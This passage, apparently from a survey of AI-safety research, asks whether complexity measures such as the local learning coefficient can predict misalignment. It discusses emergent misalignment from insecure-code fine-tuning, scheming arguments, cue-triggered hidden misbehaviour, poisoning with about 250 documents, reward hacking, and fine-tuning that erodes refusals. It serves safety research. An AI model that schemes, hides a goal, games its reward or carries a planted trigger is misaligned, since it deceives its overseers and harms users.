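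False alarms matter because most checkpoints do not precede a major change. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints and a transition soon follows ten of them. An alarm that catches eight of the ten, but also goes off at 5% of the other checkpoints, would sound about 58 times, and only about one in seven of those alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable if each alarm triggered a quick automatic test, but not if it stopped an expensive training run.

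Parameter count is a weak baseline here. It stays constant during training, so it can't signal a change within a run, and it can't explain why one of Carroll's transformers specialised while another of the same size did not. Even the number of training steps outperforms it, so outperforming parameter count would prove little. Prequential code length is not much better as a warning, because it is a running total of training losses and can't reveal a change that doesn't affect them.

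Other forecasting methods set a higher standard, and a team deciding whether to monitor the LLC should ask whether it improves on them. In one study the survey describes, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The survey also describes a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards while its answers get worse for human users. The predictor uses training diagnostics such as the diversity of the model's outputs. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that doesn't, it scores the first higher about 82% of the time.

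The survey also outlines how a developer could act on a warning by setting a monitored quantity's acceptable range and the response in advance, intervening when the quantity leaves that range, and then retesting the model. No published system does all of this at scale. The range would be especially hard to set for the LLC, because a fall in the LLC preceded a useful new ability in Hoogland's language model but accompanied a loss of robustness in the regression model.

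Developers would also need the estimates in time to act on them. For each gridworld checkpoint, Elliott and colleagues ran five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 game levels at every step, so a single estimate used 144 million levels. A developer could reduce computation by measuring less often, but might then miss a short stage such as the 2,000 steps before the language model formed its induction heads.

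## Testing complexity against unsafe behaviour

A harmful solution may be simpler or more complex than a safe one, just as a network with low complexity may have learned either a sound rule or a shortcut. A high complexity value therefore does not necessarily mean high risk.

### When the harmful solution is simpler

The clearest candidate is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code given to users without warning. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. When they fine-tuned on the same code presented as material for a security course, most of this misalignment disappeared. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley's team found misaligned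 answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48.

The training examples require only insecure code, so a model could learn the narrow rule "write insecure code" and otherwise behave as before. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared this narrow solution with the general one in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. Getting the narrow one required a penalty for changing the model's answers outside the training domain. The general solution was more efficient, in that it fitted the training data better for a weight change of a given size. It was also more stable, in that its loss rose less when they disturbed the weights.

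A loss that rises slowly under disturbance also produces a low estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC), so the general solution, the more dangerous of the two, might have the lower LLC. If it did, and the two solutions had equal loss, Bayesian learning would favour the general one, as *Patterning* (2026) implies. The odds in its favour, under the free-energy formula, are n to the power of the difference in LLC, where n is the number of examples. With 6,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of 77 to 1, and a difference of 1 gives 6,000 to 1.

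Other training recipes don't seem to avoid the general solution easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for a run that was clearly better aligned than another despite a similar or lower training loss, and found none. They tested only one model and one dataset, and they acknowledge that some runs may have reached different solutions that were all misaligned.

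In reinforcement learning, the simpler policy can also be the worse one. The mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained had a lower LLC before it learned to find the cheese than afterwards. If an agent's reward reflects what its developers want, a low LLC could mean that the agent has not yet learned the task properly.

### Simplicity and hidden goals

An older argument applies similar reasoning to scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith examined the argument at length in a 2023 report. The goal that developers intend may be complicated, but an AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well during testing. If many goals lead to equally good behaviour in training, and training favours simple solutions, it may produce an AI with one of the simplest goals rather than the intended one.

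The main objection is that the advantage of a schemer's simpler goal may be too small to matter. A capable model already has to represent what people want to predict and follow their instructions, so adopting the intended goal might take little more information than adopting another. A schemer also has to work out when to hide its real goal, which could outweigh the advantage of a simpler one.

Suppose the simpler goal takes 100 fewer bits to specify than the intended one. An ideal learner that halves a solution's weight for every extra bit would favour the simpler goal by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. But 100 bits is about 69 nats, so over a trillion training tokens, the intended goal would make up the difference if it lowered the loss by one ten-billionth of a nat per token. The argument therefore depends on the two goals giving almost exactly equal performance in training.

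Current methods also could not detect a difference of 100 bits, which is one part in 40 million of the length of a billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. Even if simplicity does favour scheming, a safety team could not expect to find a schemer by measuring the length of the whole network.

### When the harmful solution is more complex

Some harmful behaviour probably needs extra complexity. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when they asked for answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the code examples.

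A model like this has to store harmless behaviour, harmful behaviour and a rule for switching between them. That should take more information than behaving harmlessly everywhere. It may also take more than the general solution, which is to behave harmfully everywhere. Of two models with the same fault, one could therefore be more complex than a safe model and the other less complex. This is a prediction, since nobody has measured it for Dubiński's models.

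The mixed models also show how the choice of data could hide a fault. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. An LLC or effective dimension calculated on text that never mentions fish might not reflect the weights behind this behaviour. Later training on harmless conversations doesn't reliably remove such faults. After 10,000 examples, models trained on insecure code could still pass the standard questions but fail on prompts with coding cues.

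### What raw size predicts

A model's parameter count is a poor predictor of whether fine-tuning will cause emergent misalignment. Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that the effect largely fails to reproduce across open models, and Drake and Eberstadt, who found that it depends on the fine-tuning method and on how much capacity the method provides.

Misalignment also varies widely when size stays the same. Nadaf fine-tuned copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of text from different sources:

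| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmless data from four domains | 1.0% |
| Bad data from one domain, average | 15.4% |
| Bad data from four domains | 26.9% |
| Bad code and bad financial advice | 41.0% |

Training loss is a better baseline than size. In most of the model and dataset combinations that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested, misalignment rose as the loss on the bad training data fell. A complexity measure that rises during fine-tuning could therefore appear to predict misalignment when it only tracks how much the model has learned from the data.

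Parameter count also does not predict how many corrupted documents are needed to plant a hidden behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, increasing the amount of clean text in proportion to model size. They added a fixed number of poisoned documents, meant to make the model behave badly when its input contained a particular trigger. About 250 documents had a similar effect at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

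Larger models were trained on more clean text but needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents, so the necessary share of the training data fell as models grew. This doesn't show that larger models are more likely to contain hidden behaviours, since that also depends on who can add documents to the training data. The tests stopped at 13 billion parameters, far below the size of the largest current models.

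### The shape of misaligned directions

Parameter count cannot distinguish models of the same size, but geometric measures might. Nadaf tested whether misalignment corresponds to an unusually flat direction in weight space. Such a direction would explain why a model becomes misaligned so easily, because the weights could move along it with little increase in loss.

Nadaf started with three published models that other researchers had misaligned by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. From the changes in their weights, Nadaf extracted eight directions that the models had tended to move along. Nadaf then moved the original model's weights along each direction and measured how far its predictions diverged from the original predictions, as Ji and colleagues did for Pythia-1B.

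If the loss grew as the square of the distance, the direction would be an ordinary curved one, which adds 1/2 to the local learning coefficient (LLC). Growth as the fourth power would mean a flatter direction, which adds 1/4.

| | Misaligned directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Power at which divergence grows | 2.001 | 2.002 |
| LLC of the eight directions, if no combination is flat | 4 | 4 |
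| Total curvature, relative to random | 6.92 | 1 |

The loss curved more sharply along the eight directions than along random ones, and most of that curvature was in a few of the eight. The exact LLC would be the same for both sets, but effective dimension could distinguish them at a suitable α. The LLC's sensitivity to slow rises in loss gave no advantage in telling them apart.

Testing directions one at a time can miss a combination of them along which the loss is flat. Ji and colleagues give the example of the loss (u + v)², which rises quadratically when either weight moves alone but stays at zero when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. Its local learning coefficient (LLC) is 1/2, although each weight tested alone appears to contribute 1/2, for a total of 1.

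A more serious gap, which Nadaf acknowledges, is that the study does not include directions taken from harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning of any kind may move weights along sharply curved directions, because those are the ones that change a model's output, so the extra curvature may have nothing to do with misalignment. The study also compares directions within a single model and does not test whether a misaligned model differs in complexity from a safe one.

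The result is consistent with the finding that the general solution is stable, because the two studies examined different loss landscapes, and a direction can be flat in one and steep in the other. Soligo's team perturbed a fine-tuned model and measured its loss on bad advice, while Nadaf perturbed the original model and measured changes in its ordinary predictions.

### How fine-tuning can break safety training

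Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on curvature. It cites earlier work in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour but left its other abilities intact. This suggests that safety depends on a small set of sensitive directions.

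Springer and colleagues argue that a harmless fine-tuning update may miss a model's sensitive directions at first and then turn towards them, because the slope of the fine-tuning loss changes direction as the weights move across a curved landscape. Without this turn, the update should almost always miss them, because a model with billions of parameters has so many other directions.

Let t be the training time and let the weights follow the slope continuously. At the start, the slope may point very slightly into the sensitive directions, by at most ε. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them with a strength of at least γ. Measured in units that allow for how sensitive each direction is, the movement into them is at least

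γt²/2 − εt

apart from smaller terms in t³. Near the starting point, the damage to safety is at least half the square of this movement. When ε is negligible, it is therefore at least

γ²t⁴/8

Under this fourth-power law, doubling the training time multiplies the lower bound by 16. If the update pointed straight into the sensitive directions from the start, the damage would initially grow as the square of the training time, so doubling the time would only quadruple it. Fourth-power growth could explain why safety sometimes seems intact for several steps and then fails quickly.

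The law depends on several assumptions:

- The original model matches the ideal safe behaviour exactly. The team says a weaker condition is enough.
- Nearly all the curvature of the safety landscape lies in a few directions.
- The fine-tuning slope starts almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The path then bends towards them, so γ is above zero.
- Training has not gone on for long enough for higher-order terms to matter.

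The bound is also uninformative until t exceeds 2ε/γ, because the formula for the movement gives a negative value before then. It applies only from that point until the approximation breaks down, which may not be long. The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only for models and tasks that meet these conditions.

Their experiments test parts of the explanation but not the fourth power itself. They calculated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix into 4,096 random directions. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires. But if each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues in any model, so part of this pattern comes from the method.

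The team then fine-tuned two models on seven datasets. A separate language model rated their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows some of the results.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
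| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Training on school mathematics did much more damage to the smaller model, but the two models come from different families, so the difference may not be due to size. Two of the LoRA runs on harmless data did no measurable damage, which is evidence against the claim that degradation is unavoidable.

Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score to predict the damage. The score measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights in the sensitive directions, counting movement in sharply curved directions more heavily. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the score was higher for most of the dangerous datasets than for the harmless ones. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. It damaged safety badly, but its score did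 not stand out. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm.

The overlap score is promising because it distinguishes between models with the same number of parameters, but it requires the weight changes from a completed fine-tuning run. In this form, developers cannot use it as a warning before training. The score also grows with the overall size of the weight change, so showing that curvature matters would require comparing the score with that size alone. The main results don't include this comparison.

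One could test the theory directly by measuring γ before fine-tuning and checking whether it predicts the damage. This looks feasible for models with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters, although the team thinks the necessary curvature calculation would take too much compute. The path is bent by the product of the fine-tuning loss's Hessian and its gradient, which takes little compute to calculate, and the Lanczos method can approximate the sensitive directions.

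### Correcting a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) also applies singular learning theory to a practical fault in a larger model, a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which people have marked the better one, and developers use its scores to train language models. Because people choose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs in common datasets, reward models learn to favour length, and they usually exaggerate the preference.

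Instead of the LLC, the study uses susceptibility, which measures how a model's expected loss on a benchmark would change if one training pair had more influence. The study estimates it by sampling weights near the trained ones with SGLD, the method used to estimate the LLC. If the sampled weights that do badly on a training pair also tend to do badly on the benchmark, giving that pair more influence should lower the benchmark loss. Susceptibility is the negative covariance between the two losses, after subtracting the average training loss from the pair's loss.

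Wang and colleagues estimated this for every training pair. They then specified the change they wanted, calculated the training-pair weights that should produce it, and retrained the reward model. Their benchmark, RM-Bench, has three parts. In the Easy part, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In the Hard part, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the Normal part, both answers have the same style. The team specified worse results on Easy and better results on Hard, either for the whole benchmark or separately for each of five subject areas.

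| Accuracy | Original data | Reweighted, whole benchmark | Reweighted, by subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench average | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2, another benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the whole-benchmark target, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 percentage points to 17. The gain on Hard almost equalled the loss on Easy, and accuracy on Normal fell slightly. The reward model therefore relied less on style but was no better at judging content.

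Reweighting also made the model much worse at judging answers to safety-section requests that deserved a reply. The team traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing their influence. A single complexity value could not give an evaluator this kind of explanation. The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in models of 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and worked partially on a model from another family.

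This is strong evidence that susceptibilities can help correct a known bias, because the team retrained the model and measured the effect with five random seeds. The evidence doesn't depend on whether the sampler explored the loss landscape correctly. But the study is not evidence that a lower LLC makes a reward model safer, since it doesn't use the LLC to predict the fault. Ji and colleagues also list it among the large-scale applications where nobody has separated the contribution of singular learning theory from that of ordinary curvature.

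### A matched-model experiment

No published study appears to have tested parameter count, description length, effective dimension or the LLC against a safety outcome in finished models of equal size. Nadaf's work comes closest, but compares directions instead of models. The experiment would not be especially difficult:

1. Train 20 pairs of adapters of the same rank on one open model. In each pair, train one adapter on bad advice and the other on harmless advice, with the same subjects, amount of text and random seed.
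2. Save checkpoints often, and choose a checkpoint from each adapter so that the two have nearly the same training loss.
3. Have someone outside the measuring team remove the labels and shuffle the files.
4. Fix the settings for every complexity measure, calculate it on the same text for all 40 models, and record the results before anyone tests the models' behaviour.
5. Have another team test the models for misalignment, including with prompts that resemble the training data.
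6. Reveal the labels and count how often each measure picked out the faulty model in a pair.

Because the models are the same size, parameter count would identify the faulty one only by chance, so partial correlation is unnecessary. The remaining differences in training loss and the overall size of the weight change are harder baselines to beat. Another baseline is to ask each model a few direct questions. If the answers identify the faulty models as well as the complexity measure does, the measure adds nothing in practice.

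The researchers would have to state in advance whether they expect the faulty model to be simpler or more complex. A measure unrelated to the fault has a 2% chance of identifying the faulty model in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, and this doubles to 4% if the researchers may choose the direction afterwards. Testing several measures further raises the chance of a false positive, so with three measures a threshold of 16 pairs would be safer.

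Insecure code would be a poor choice of training data for 14-billion-parameter models. Nadaf's models of that size gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. Mixtures of data from four domains would be better, since the models gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time after training on the bad mixture and 1.0% after training on the harmless one.

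Even a successful result could reflect only the difference between the two datasets. A third group of adapters, trained on unusual but harmless data such as advice in an odd writing style, would help rule this out. A stricter test would train all the adapters on the same bad advice and compare Soligo's general solution with the narrow one, though the penalty that produces the narrow solution might itself affect complexity.

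The team should then repeat the experiment with models that misbehave only after a cue, and calculate each measure with and without the cue in the text. If a measure detects the fault only when the text contains the cue, an evaluator would already have to know the cue to find the fault this way.
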